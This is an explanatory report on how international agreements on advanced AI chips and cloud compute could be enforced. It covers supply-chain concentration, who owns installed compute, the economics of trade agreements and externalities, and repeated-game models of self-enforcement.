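# The enforceability of international agreements on advanced chips and cloud compute

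## What these agreements cover and who supplies chips and compute

Companies train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems on specialised processors, known as AI chips or accelerators, which they install by the thousand in data centres. "Compute" means the calculating capacity that these chips provide. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of the fastest chips to China. Since then governments have made arrangements with one another about who may buy chips and chipmaking machines, and researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further by limiting what anyone may do with them.

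One Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, one Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. This concentration could make an international agreement easier to enforce, because there are few parties to persuade and few sites to watch. It could also make enforcement harder, because a government that hosts the only supplier can break the agreement without losing customers to a rival, and the countries that would want to punish it still need the product. The effect depends on what the agreement requires suppliers to do and which part of enforcement is being considered.

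### Three types of agreement and four enforcement tasks

In a supply-denial agreement, suppliers agree to withhold a good from certain buyers. The Netherlands and Japan reached such an understanding with the United States in January 2023, covering advanced chipmaking machines for China, but the three governments published no text. In an assured-access agreement, suppliers promise to keep supplying a buyer. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced such a framework in May 2025. Under it, the Emirates would gain access to large numbers of advanced American chips in return for commitments on investment and on preventing the chips from reaching others.

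A use-limit agreement restricts what the owners of chips or data centres may do with them and adds checks on compliance. So far, such agreements have only been proposed. One of the most detailed proposals is a treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues (2025), which would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and switch off hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares it with seven other proposals and finds that most of the measures recur across them.

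Agreements and drafts can combine these types. The Emirati framework attaches conditions to access, and the Scher draft would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. The types are still worth distinguishing because each is breached by a different act. A sale breaches supply denial, a refusal to sell breaches assured access, and a prohibited computation breaches a use limit. Customs officers would not see that computation because it takes place inside a building.

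Enforcing any of these agreements involves four tasks. The necessary parties have to join, since a supplier outside a denial agreement can fill the orders that members turn down. Someone has to detect breaches. The other parties then have to respond with measures that harm the offender more than it gained from the breach, and be willing to accept their own share of the harm. Finally, the agreement has to bind its strongest member, which has the least to fear from leaving.

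Much of the technical writing covers only part of this list. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, study only the mechanisms that verify and enforce compliance. They exclude the rules of an agreement, the institution that applies them, and legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Showing that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre provides good evidence about detection but almost no evidence about whether a government would let the inspectors in.

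### The supply chain, step by step

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies whose work includes advising members on competition policy, describes AI compute as a chain of connected markets with high barriers to entry and often only a few suppliers at each level. The number of suppliers varies considerably between levels.

Lithography machines project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. For coarser patterns, chipmakers use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which are sold by ASML and by Nikon and Canon of Japan. ASML buys the mirrors for its EUV machines from Zeiss in Germany. It builds the light sources in California, which gives the US government a legal basis for regulating the machines.

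A wafer also passes through hundreds of other operations, in which machines deposit thin films, etch them away, implant ions, clean the surface and measure the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are the largest makers of these tools. Each type of tool is a separate market, with either one dominant producer or several, so no single market share figure covers them all.

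Fabrication turns blank wafers into working chips. Most designers of AI chips own no factory and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to do it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). None of its rivals reached 6%, according to the Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research, another research firm, put TSMC's share at 75% in the third quarter, up from 73% in the second, as reported by Lahiri (2026) in *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including phone processors and old, cheap chips. TSMC's share of the advanced logic chips at issue here is higher,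 since it fabricates almost all of them, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

An AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. Only SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) reports that SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58% to 50% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 21% to 33%. Shaik's *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (2026) attributes these estimates to Counterpoint.

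Advanced packaging joins the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a common base with very dense wiring. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. A country that could fabricate good processors on its own would still need HBM and a packaging line to make a competitive accelerator.

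Although chips are designed before they are made, designers are commercially closer to the customer than manufacturers are. Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. AMD is a smaller American rival, Huawei is the main Chinese one, and Google and Amazon design chips chiefly for their own data centres. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that Google has about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share runs on its own design, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Google's TPUs therefore make up roughly 19% of the total, a substantial exception to Nvidia's lead. They diversify supply less than that share suggests, because Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia all rely on TSMC to make their most advanced chips.

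At the end of the supply chain, cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out their use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned 61% of world cloud infrastructure revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group estimates reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI services account for only about a third of that market. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists the smaller providers, which now include two AI developers, SpaceX/xAI and Anthropic.

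| Step | Main suppliers | Home countries | Latest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines (EUV) | ASML | Netherlands | 100% | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Differ by type of tool | – |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC, UMC, GlobalFoundries | Taiwan, South Korea, China, Taiwan, United States | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4%, 3.9%, 3.2% of foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | The Tribune |
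| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, South Korea, United States | 50%, 33%, 18% of revenue, Q2 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Dominant; no rival of similar scale | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | United States; China (Huawei) | Google's own TPUs about 19% of compute sold since 2022; Nvidia the largest | Epoch AI |
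| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Alibaba | United States; China (Alibaba) | 26%, 19%, 16%, 4%, 4% of all cloud infrastructure revenue, Q3 2026 | ChannelNews |

The rows are not fully independent. The OECD points to growing integration between levels, and to cross-shareholdings and investment partnerships. Google, for example, designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else, rents them out and trains its own models on them. A negotiator who added up the suppliers in each row would overcount the parties.

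### Measuring concentration, by firm and by country

Economists usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the suppliers' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large suppliers more weight. If one supplier has 90% of a market and another has 10%, the index is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Ten equal suppliers give 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. A monopoly scores 1, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated (the threshold appears there as 1,800 because shares are squared as percentages). One divided by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, which is about 1.2 for the 90–10 market.

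Firms make chips, but governments sign agreements, and a government can speak for several firms at once. The index can therefore take countries as its units. If two firms with shares a and b have the same home country, grouping them raises the index by 2ab, so concentration by country is at least as high as concentration by firm. Applied to the shares above, the calculation gives these approximate results:

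| Market | HHI by firm | HHI by home country |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry revenue, Q2 2026 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| High-bandwidth memory, Q2 2026 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Cloud infrastructure, Q3 2026 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The country figures for foundries and cloud are minimums, because they leave out small suppliers whose home country is not given in the published shares. (The memory shares add up to 101%, presumably through rounding.) In foundries the firm and country measures barely differ, since TSMC alone accounts for nearly all of both. In cloud they differ widely, because the market falls below the American threshold for high concentration when measured by firm, yet companies headquartered in the United States take at least 72% of the revenue. The cloud market is therefore concentrated for an agreement that needs the consent of governments, but fairly fragmented for one that needs the day-to-day cooperation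 of providers.

A company's home country is only a rough guide to who has control. Lahiri reports that Taiwan's TSMC already makes Nvidia chips in Arizona and has committed $265 billion to manufacturing in the United States. Taiwan's legal status is a further difficulty that no index captures. Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not join an ordinary multilateral treaty without a special formula, such as the "separate customs territory" under which it entered the World Trade Organization in 2002.

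The index also does not show how the steps combine. An accelerator has to pass through every step, so a buyer can be denied the finished product at a single chokepoint, meaning a step with very few suppliers and no ready substitute, if all the suppliers there refuse. Assured access requires at least one willing supplier at every step, so a promise from the chip designer is worth little if the government that hosts the foundry has made none. Concentration at a chokepoint therefore makes denial simpler to organise, because fewer parties must agree, but it also makes assurance more fragile, because the buyer has nowhere else to go if the one supplier changes its mind.

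### Who owns the chips already in use

Supply controls apply to new chips. A limit on use must also cover chips already in data centres, which makes the owners of those chips the relevant parties. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of ownership, measured in H100-equivalents, which convert each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic into a number of Nvidia H100 processors. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These figures are based on chips by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to an Epoch estimate quoted by chipbriefing (2026) in *Weekly*.

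Koopmanschap and Barten use the same data to give a world total of 20.2 million chips. Epoch could assign 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to a named company. Of the rest, Chinese owners as a group hold 1.12 million, and a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones holds 3.36 million. The paper calls these units "chips", but they are probably H100-equivalents. Its figure for China is very close to the 1.16 million above, and a count of physical chips should be much higher because many of the chips that Chinese companies have bought, such as Nvidia's H20, are far slower than an H100.

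An inspectorate could rely on such a register to a fair extent for the largest owners, because their purchases show up in chip vendors' accounts and in their own disclosures. Epoch also reports ranges of uncertainty around many of its estimates. Coverage is weakest where a cheat would want to hide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total and does not record where chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a separate Epoch survey, which targeted only large facilities, had located the data centres that house 15% of the 20.2 million. The residual group, at 3.36 million, is also large. If the unit is indeed the H100-equivalent, that is more than five times the compute that SpaceXAI, one of the five leading American developers, was using at the end of 2025.

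That comparison uses Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates who uses AI chips, regardless of who owns them. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and both rented nearly all of them from cloud companies. A limit on training large models would therefore have to bind developers that own little hardware, through cloud companies that do not necessarily know what their customers are computing. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, so the December figures are a poor guide to the stock in December 2026.

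### What is in force in December 2026

The strongest instruments now in force are national. The United States controls exports of advanced chips and the tools to make them. In November 2026 BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers these controls, extended them to remote access to "super intelligence (SI) chips". SI has been the US government's official term for AI since September. The rule has been in force since 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). These controls bind companies under domestic law but give other governments no right to demand that the United States keep, tighten or evenly apply them.

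Governments coordinate informally, as with the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools, and make non-binding declarations, such as the US-led Pax Silica declaration of December 2025 on supply chains. Some trade deals, such as the one the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025, also contain clauses on export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an older body in which some forty states agree on lists of sensitive goods, including semiconductors, but each member makes its own licensing decisions.

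No binding multilateral limit on compute appears to be in force. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no ceiling on chips or training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Its developer then has extra testing and reporting duties, but the Act does not limit the size of the models that a developer who meets those duties may train.

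## What trade agreements correct, and why chips are a different case

Binding international agreements are common for trade but not for limits on compute. *The Purpose of Trade Agreements* (Grossman, 2016) reports that the World Trade Organization (WTO) had 162 members by the end of November 2015, and that they conducted more than 96% of world trade. Economists explain these agreements by looking for an externality, an effect on others that a decision-maker does not take into account. A government that sets its tariffs alone ignores the losses it causes abroad, and an agreement gives it a reason to consider them. The same reasoning applies to chips, except that avoiding some of the losses there means trading less.

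### Why a large country restricts trade

A small country that taxes its imports mostly harms its own consumers. A country that buys a large share of the world's supply can shift part of the tax onto foreign sellers, who lower their prices to keep selling to it. A large exporter can likewise tax its exports and make foreign buyers pay more, because they have few other suppliers. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports relative to the price of its imports. When a country moves world prices in its own favour, the loss to its trading partners is called a terms-of-trade externality.

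Suppose that all the suppliers of a good are in one country and all the buyers are in another. The buyers will take Q units at a price of P = 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. If the suppliers compete, they sell at cost, so the price is 20 and buyers take 80 units. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, is ½ × 80 × 80 = 3,200. The suppliers make no profit.

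Now the supplying government taxes each exported unit at 40. The price rises to 60 and sales halve to 40. The buyers' surplus falls to ½ × 40 × 40 = 800, a loss of 2,400, while the government collects 40 × 40 = 1,600. The remaining 800 is surplus lost on the 40 units no longer sold, for which buyers would have paid more than the cost of production. No other tax would bring the supplying country more. Antràs and Staiger (2012), in *Trade Agreements and the Nature of Price Determination*, give the general formula, in which the best export tax equals the price divided by the elasticity of import demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%). At a price of 60 the elasticity here is 1.5, and 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40.

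Suppose the buying country is also the only supplier of a second good, with the same costs and demand. If neither government taxes its exports, each country has a surplus of 3,200. If only one does, its country gets 4,800 and the other gets 800. If both tax, each country gets 2,400. Each government does better by taxing, whatever the other does, but both countries are better off when neither taxes than when both do. An agreement to drop the taxes raises each country's surplus by 800, and the prospect of renewed taxes gives each a reason to keep it.

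Grossman traces this reasoning to Harry Johnson, who in 1953 modelled tariffs as a game between two governments. Once each government has set the tariff that is best for itself, it loses almost nothing from a small cut, because the better price it gets from the last bit of tariff just balances the trade it gives up. Its partner, however, clearly gains from the cut. Each government can therefore offer the other a valuable concession at little loss to itself.

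The bargain depends on both sides having something to concede. If the second good is removed from the example, the supplying country gets 1,600 with its tax and nothing without it, so it would never sign a plain free-trade agreement. Grossman notes that a country may fare worse under free trade than in a tariff war, in which case the agreement has to include a transfer. In the example, any payment from the buyers between 1,600 and 2,400 would leave both sides better off. No chip supplier is as independent as the one in the example, because the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States all need parts or machines from one another. But a government that hosts a chokepoint will still expect compensation for giving up the power it brings, and a buyer with little to offer may get no agreement.

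Governments also respond to lobbies, so Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled politicians who weigh general welfare against campaign contributions. The tariffs these politicians negotiate still favour well-organised industries, but no longer include the part that exploited foreigners. Donald Regan and Wilfred Ethier object that negotiators talk about protectionism and never about the terms of trade. Grossman replies that politicians need only prefer cheap imports and high prices for exports to behave as the theory assumes. Some evidence supports him. *The Design of Trade Agreements* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2016) summarises a test which found that 16 countries that joined the WTO in its first decade tended to cut tariffs most on the goods where they had the most power to push costs onto foreign exporters. But the theory fits export subsidies badly. A subsidy lowers the price for foreign buyers,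 so in the basic model governments should welcome it, yet WTO rules forbid export subsidies on manufactured goods.

### What changes when the seller has market power

The suppliers in the example competed with one another. At a chokepoint there may be only one firm, and a monopolist facing the same buyers would charge 60 without any tax, because that price maximizes its profit, at 1,600. *Profit Shifting and Trade Agreements in Imperfectly Competitive Markets* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2009) finds that a monopolist's government has no reason to tax exports if the firm has no customers at home, because the firm's interest is then the same as the country's. ASML and TSMC come close to this case, since they sell most of their output abroad. Nvidia also has very large customers in the United States, which may give the American government a further motive to tax exports, because in the same model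 an export tax can lower the monopolist's price at home.

A treaty banning export taxes would therefore not change a monopolist's price. Ding, Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy (2026) argue in *Markups as Shadow Tariffs* that a firm's markup over cost works like a tariff, moving surplus to the countries whose firms earn excess profits abroad. By that reasoning, the owners of a chokepoint already collect much of what they could gain from a restrictive trade policy.

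The buying country's government can take back some of the profit by putting a tariff on the monopolist's good. If the tariff is about 27, the firm absorbs half of it by lowering its own price. The buying country's total, including tariff revenue, rises from 800 to about 1,070, and the monopolist's profit falls from 1,600 to about 710. Together, the two countries lose a further 620 or so. Where firms from both countries compete, a tariff can also move some of the foreign firm's profit to its domestic rival, which economists call profit shifting.

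James Brander and Barbara Spencer, whose models Grossman surveys, studied two firms from different countries that export to a third. When the firms compete by choosing how much to sell, each government is tempted to subsidise its own firm so that the rival sells less. If both governments do this, the subsidies roughly cancel out and the exporting countries end up transferring money to the buyers. When the firms compete on price, governments tend to tax exports, and the exporting countries would gain jointly by taxing even more. In both cases, an agreement among only the exporting countries benefits them at the importers' expense. A supply-denial agreement also includes only exporting countries, so buyers have reason to suspect it even when its stated purpose is security.

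Governments can also use trade policy to attract factories. In models that go back to Anthony Venables, a tariff raises the profits of producing at home, so firms enter there and leave the other country. Consumers at home then pay for transport and trade barriers on fewer of the goods they buy, while consumers abroad pay for them on more. *A 'new trade' theory of GATT/WTO negotiations* (Ossa, 2008) bases a theory of trade agreements on this relocation externality. The theory only partly fits chips. A processor is light and cheap to ship, so a nearby factory saves its buyers little, and governments that pay for chip factories probably want secure supply. The relocation models also assume that new firms can enter freely, which nobody can do in EUV lithography. Ossa later developed a variant without free entry, in which profit shifting replaces relocation.

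### Whether the terms of trade are still the only problem

In their paper on profit shifting and in *Delocation and Trade Agreements in Imperfectly Competitive Markets* (2009), Bagwell and Staiger find that the terms-of-trade externality remains the only reason for an agreement under both kinds of market power. They ask which trade taxes governments would choose if each ignored its gain from moving the world price but kept all its other aims, such as profits for its own firms or low prices for its own consumers. In their models, those taxes are efficient, meaning that no change could help one government without hurting another. This is because a government with its own taxes on imports and exports has already put domestic prices where it wants them, so a small change in those prices caused by a foreign policy neither helps nor harms it.

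The result holds only under several conditions. Governments must have a complete set of trade instruments, so that they can tax or subsidise both imports and exports. Buyers' demand for the good must not depend on their incomes. The agreement must include all the affected countries. Grossman points out that if it leaves out the importers and governments lack some instruments, profit shifting returns as a separate motive. The effects on other countries must also come through markets. A related Bagwell–Staiger model that Grossman surveys allows for domestic rules on pollution and product safety but excludes cross-border pollution.

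Chip policy fails to meet at least three of these conditions. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and WTO rules forbid many export subsidies, so governments use licences and bans instead. A denial agreement deliberately excludes the importer. And the effects that worry governments most, military and catastrophic ones, do not occur through market prices.

The result is disputed even for ordinary goods. Ossa holds that an agreement can correct relocation as well as the terms of trade. Bagwell and Staiger attribute the difference to his assumptions, which let income affect demand and leave out export policies. Grossman doubts their benchmark because he sees no circumstances in which a government would ignore the terms of trade while caring about everything else. He also thinks much of the dispute is about terminology. For enforcement, the terminology matters less than which countries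 take part. An agreement that corrects profit shifting among exporters can work without the buyers, while one that corrects a harm to buyers needs their consent, or at least needs their interests to be represented.

Bargained prices pose a more practical difficulty. *Offshoring and the Role of Trade Agreements* (Antràs and Staiger, 2012) finds that in a competitive market, or under a simple monopoly, governments need to negotiate only over tariffs, provided that each promises not to undo the agreed volume of trade through domestic policy. This is not enough when a buyer and a seller negotiate a price between themselves and no outside market constrains it. The paper studies a supplier that makes a part for one particular customer. Because the customer can hold out for a lower price once the part exists, the supplier invests too little in making it. Each government then uses its policies to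 shift the bargain towards its own firms, and an efficient agreement has to restrain policies on the finished product as well as on the part.

Much of the chip supply chain resembles this case. Nvidia designs its processors around TSMC's manufacturing and packaging, and ASML's machines depend on mirrors from Zeiss. A promise about tariffs or export licences would be incomplete if the host government could still put pressure on the buyer through subsidies, investment demands or domestic regulation. Antràs and Staiger expect such trade to need more individual agreements and to be less suited to simple general rules. Their evidence is only suggestive. Countries joining the WTO made smaller tariff cuts in industries that use many customised inputs, but the pattern is less clear with another measure of customisation.

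### The same restriction as a problem and as a remedy

In the export-tax example, the buyers lost 2,400, the supplying country gained 1,600 and the world lost 800. Now suppose that each unit sold does harm worth 40 to third countries, which neither make nor buy the good. The full cost of a unit is then 60. Buyers value only the first 40 units at 60 or more, so the efficient quantity is 40, which is the quantity sold under the tax.

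| | 80 units sold | 40 units sold | Effect of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 3,200 | 800 | −2,400 |
| Supplying country | 0 | 1,600 | +1,600 |
| **World, without harm to others** | 3,200 | 2,400 | **−800** |
| Third countries, with harm of 40 per unit | −3,200 | −1,600 | +1,600 |
| **World, with that harm** | 0 | 800 | **+800** |

A trade agreement that abolished the tax would leave the world 800 better off in the first situation and 800 worse off in the second. The buyers lose 2,400 from the tax in both, so their complaint is the same. Buyers can observe the restriction but not the supplier's reason for it.

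If the harm per unit is h, efficient sales are 80 − h, while a supplier looking only to its own gain always sells 40, so the two match only when h is 40. When h is 10, the tax avoids damage of 400 at a cost of 800, so free trade would be better. The tax beats free trade only when h is above 20. When h is above 40, the supplier has to sell less than the amount that maximizes its profit. If h is 60, for example, efficient sales are 20 units, and the supplying country earns 1,200 instead of 1,600, which gives it a reason to cheat. An agreement among chip suppliers is therefore easy to keep while restraint raises their profits, and harder to keep when safety requires them to give up profit.

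A cut in quantity also reduces sales to harmless buyers. Suppose the average harm of 40 comes from half the buyers, who do harm of 80 with each unit, while the other half do none. The tax cuts both groups equally and leaves the world with a surplus of 800. Refusing the harmful users and supplying the rest at cost leads to the same 40 sales but doubles the surplus to 1,600. This is the economic case for limits on use, and the extra 800 is the most it would be worth spending to tell the two groups apart. The supplying country, however, earns nothing from selling at cost. If it has to choose between a blanket restriction and open sales to every safe customer, it earns more from the restriction.

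### Four harms from chips and compute

The example lumped all the harm to third countries together, but selling a chip can hurt some people and withholding it can hurt others.

| | Caused by | Who bears it | Through prices? | Can it be reversed? | Can the victim retaliate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price and rent effects | Restricting supply | Buyers; rival producers | Yes, including profits | Mostly | Yes, if it supplies something the other side needs |
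| Military advantage | Supplying an adversary | The supplier's own country and its allies | No | In part | Yes, but retaliation may feed an arms race |
| Accident or misuse | Supplying a careless or malicious user | Potentially everyone | No | Not if the damage is catastrophic | Seldom in time |
| Lost access | Restricting supply | Poorer countries | In part | Chips can arrive later; lost years cannot | Rarely |

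Trade agreements usually deal with price and rent effects. If a supplier lifts its restriction, the price falls back and most of the harm stops. But a buyer that has built its own industry in the meantime may not return as a customer.

*Power Politics and International Trade* (Gowa and Mansfield, 1993) argued that trade has security externalities, because it makes both partners richer and either government can turn its gains into military power. Exporting firms don't take this effect into account, though it benefits their own country when the buyer is an ally and harms it when the buyer is an adversary. The paper found that allies trade more with each other, especially when two great powers dominate world politics. AI chips can add to military power more directly than income from trade does, because armed forces can use the chips themselves. Recalling the chips later would not undo what the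 buyer had learned from them.

This externality favours agreements among allies and hinders those between rivals. When one side gains the military advantage that the other loses, their only common interest is in avoiding a costly race or an accident.

Accidents and misuse are different because they can harm countries that took no part in the trade. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) includes a wide range of harms under AI safety, from biased decisions and breaches of privacy to catastrophic failures and the loss of human control. A company can correct a biased system and pay compensation, but no comparable remedy exists after a catastrophe. Even after a smaller incident, victims may be unable to prove who was responsible.

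The remedies for the military and accident risks would cause some countries to lose access to compute. Blomquist and colleagues compare the position of poorer countries to that of developing countries in the climate negotiations, which feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Governments responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". For compute, a similar principle might mean assured access for countries that accept checks. Without one, poorer countries would be harmed by a restriction they had no part in designing, and they have few exports they could use to press for better terms.

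### Why equivalent retaliation suits price harms

When a government loses a WTO dispute and does not comply, the winner may seek permission to withdraw concessions of equivalent value, for instance by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. This remedy, like the original bargain, is based on reciprocity. Bagwell and Staiger define reciprocity as tariff changes that alter the value of a country's exports and imports equally, and they show that such changes leave the terms of trade unchanged. In the example with two goods, a country that breaks the agreement gets 4,800 until its partner restores its own tax. It then gets 2,400, less than the 3,200 it had under the agreement.

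Retaliation works in trade disputes because the injured country can measure its loss in money, respond with trade restrictions of its own, and lift them when the offender complies. The WTO remedy normally does not repay losses already suffered, but that matters less when the harm ends with the policy that caused it.

None of this works well for a severe accident. No tariff could match the harm of a catastrophe, the victims may buy too little from the offender for their tariffs to hurt, and a return to compliance would not repair the damage. Punishing the offender afterward is also a weak deterrent, because a government that permits a reckless training run does not intend the accident and would suffer from it too. The penalty has to apply to the forbidden act, such as the training run or the sale, and someone has to detect that act in time. Military advantage is only a little easier to handle,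 since the parties cannot agree on how much trade a given gain in power is worth. Trade law also gives governments wide room for security measures. China tested how wide when it brought a WTO complaint against the American chip controls.

Supporters of chip agreements reply, with good reason, that suppliers can act before any harm occurs. Large AI systems need many chips, and a buyer that refuses inspection can lose its next delivery long before it builds anything dangerous. Withholding supply prevents the damage directly, whereas a tariff can only punish the offender afterward. Suppliers can also resume deliveries if they were mistaken, so the measure is easier to reverse than the harm it guards against.

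The reply is stronger for new chips than for those already installed, which would age but keep working after a cut in supply. A cut would therefore stop a buyer that still needed many more chips, but not one that had enough. It also wouldn't work against the supplier. If the United States broke a limit on use, the other members would need some way to put pressure on it other than withholding American chips.

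### Whether AI safety is a global public good

Economists call a good public if one person's use does not reduce what is left for others and nobody can keep others from using it. A stable climate and the eradication of a disease are standard international examples. Protection from a catastrophic AI accident has both features, since it would cover every country, including those that had not paid for it. Blomquist and colleagues expect the usual result, free riding, because a company or government bears the full cost of its precautions but receives only part of the benefit. It therefore does too little and hopes that others will do more.

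They also give reasons for caution. Calling safety a shared duty may blur the responsibility of the few companies and governments that create most of the risk. Some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Better methods for seeing how a model works, for example, could help developers as well as inspectors. Governments may therefore not want to share such research with rivals. Critics of the whole framework say it treats the matter as a market failure and draws attention away from unequal access. Advocates also disagree about what the public good is. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice emphasised safety protocols and verification, while the Manhattan Declaration of the same year put scientific understanding first.

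Chips are a private good, since one data centre's processors are unavailable to another and a supplier can refuse to sell. This gives a chip agreement an advantage over most climate agreements, because its members can use access to chips to reward those who help to provide safety, which is a public good. How much this helps depends on the kind of safety needed. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between public goods that need everyone's combined effort, those that depend on the weakest participant, and those that a single breakthrough can provide. If the danger is one reckless developer anywhere in the world, safety depends on the weakest participant, and suppliers at a chokepoint can withhold chips from that developer even when its own government will not act. If safety depends on a research breakthrough, withholding chips contributes little and could slow the researchers down.

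A large state may also find it worthwhile to provide safety alone. Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a good to provide it without the others, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the great powers might be in that position. They add that such a state could set standards that mainly serve its own interests, and that separate decisions by several great powers might still contribute to a race.

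All of this depends on the size of the risk, about which informed people disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so roughly half or more put it lower. These are opinions rather than measurements, and AI has changed a great deal since the survey. Governments may differ even more, because some fear a rival's AI capabilities more than they fear an accident. In the worked example, a government that puts the harm at 10 per unit would regard a halving of sales as exploitation, while one that puts it at 40 would regard the same cut as exactly right. The two governments could agree on how many chips a supplier had sold and still disagree about whether it was cheating.

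## How the number of suppliers affects self-enforcement in theory

No court can order a government to keep an agreement about chips. The same is true of trade agreements, which Bagwell and Staiger note must be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep the agreement given how the others would respond to a breach. Economists study self-enforcement with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice in every period and can react to each other's earlier choices. In the simplest such game, having fewer suppliers makes an agreement easier to keep. But that game describes a cartel, whose members share a profit, and it fits less well when suppliers have promised to refuse a buyer or to keep serving one.

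### How patient the suppliers must be

Suppose n equal suppliers agree to charge a high price and split a total profit of Π each period, so each gets Π/n. Any one of them could cut its price slightly, serve every customer and take all of Π until the others notice. The others then compete, and nobody earns a profit after that.

Whether cheating pays depends on patience. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar in the next period is worth today, so a supplier with a δ of 0.9 would accept 90 cents now instead. A supplier that keeps the agreement gets

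Π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π / [n(1 − δ)]

and a supplier that cheats gets Π once. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Three suppliers therefore need a δ of at least 0.67, and ten need 0.90. The threshold rises because a supplier with a third of the profit can only triple its income by cheating, while one with a tenth can multiply it by ten. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion.

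If a breach stays hidden for k periods, the cheat collects Π in each of them, which is worth Π(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) today. The condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

| Suppliers | Lowest δ if others notice after one period | Lowest δ if they notice after four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Slow detection can cancel the advantage of having few suppliers. Three suppliers who take four periods to notice a breach need about as much patience to sustain an agreement as ten who notice after one. A supplier would struggle to hide the delivery of a large lithography machine for long, but a company could run a prohibited computation for months inside an ordinary data centre. Having few parties is therefore more useful for limiting sales than for limiting use.

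The discount factor, δ, depends on the interest rate and on how likely suppliers think future profits are to arrive. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which is enough to sustain an agreement among eleven suppliers if they notice breaches within a year. If they also expect the buyer's orders to shrink by 20% a year because it is building its own industry, their effective δ falls to 0.8/1.1, or 0.73, which is enough for three suppliers but not four. A minister who expects to lose the next election may give the future even less weight.

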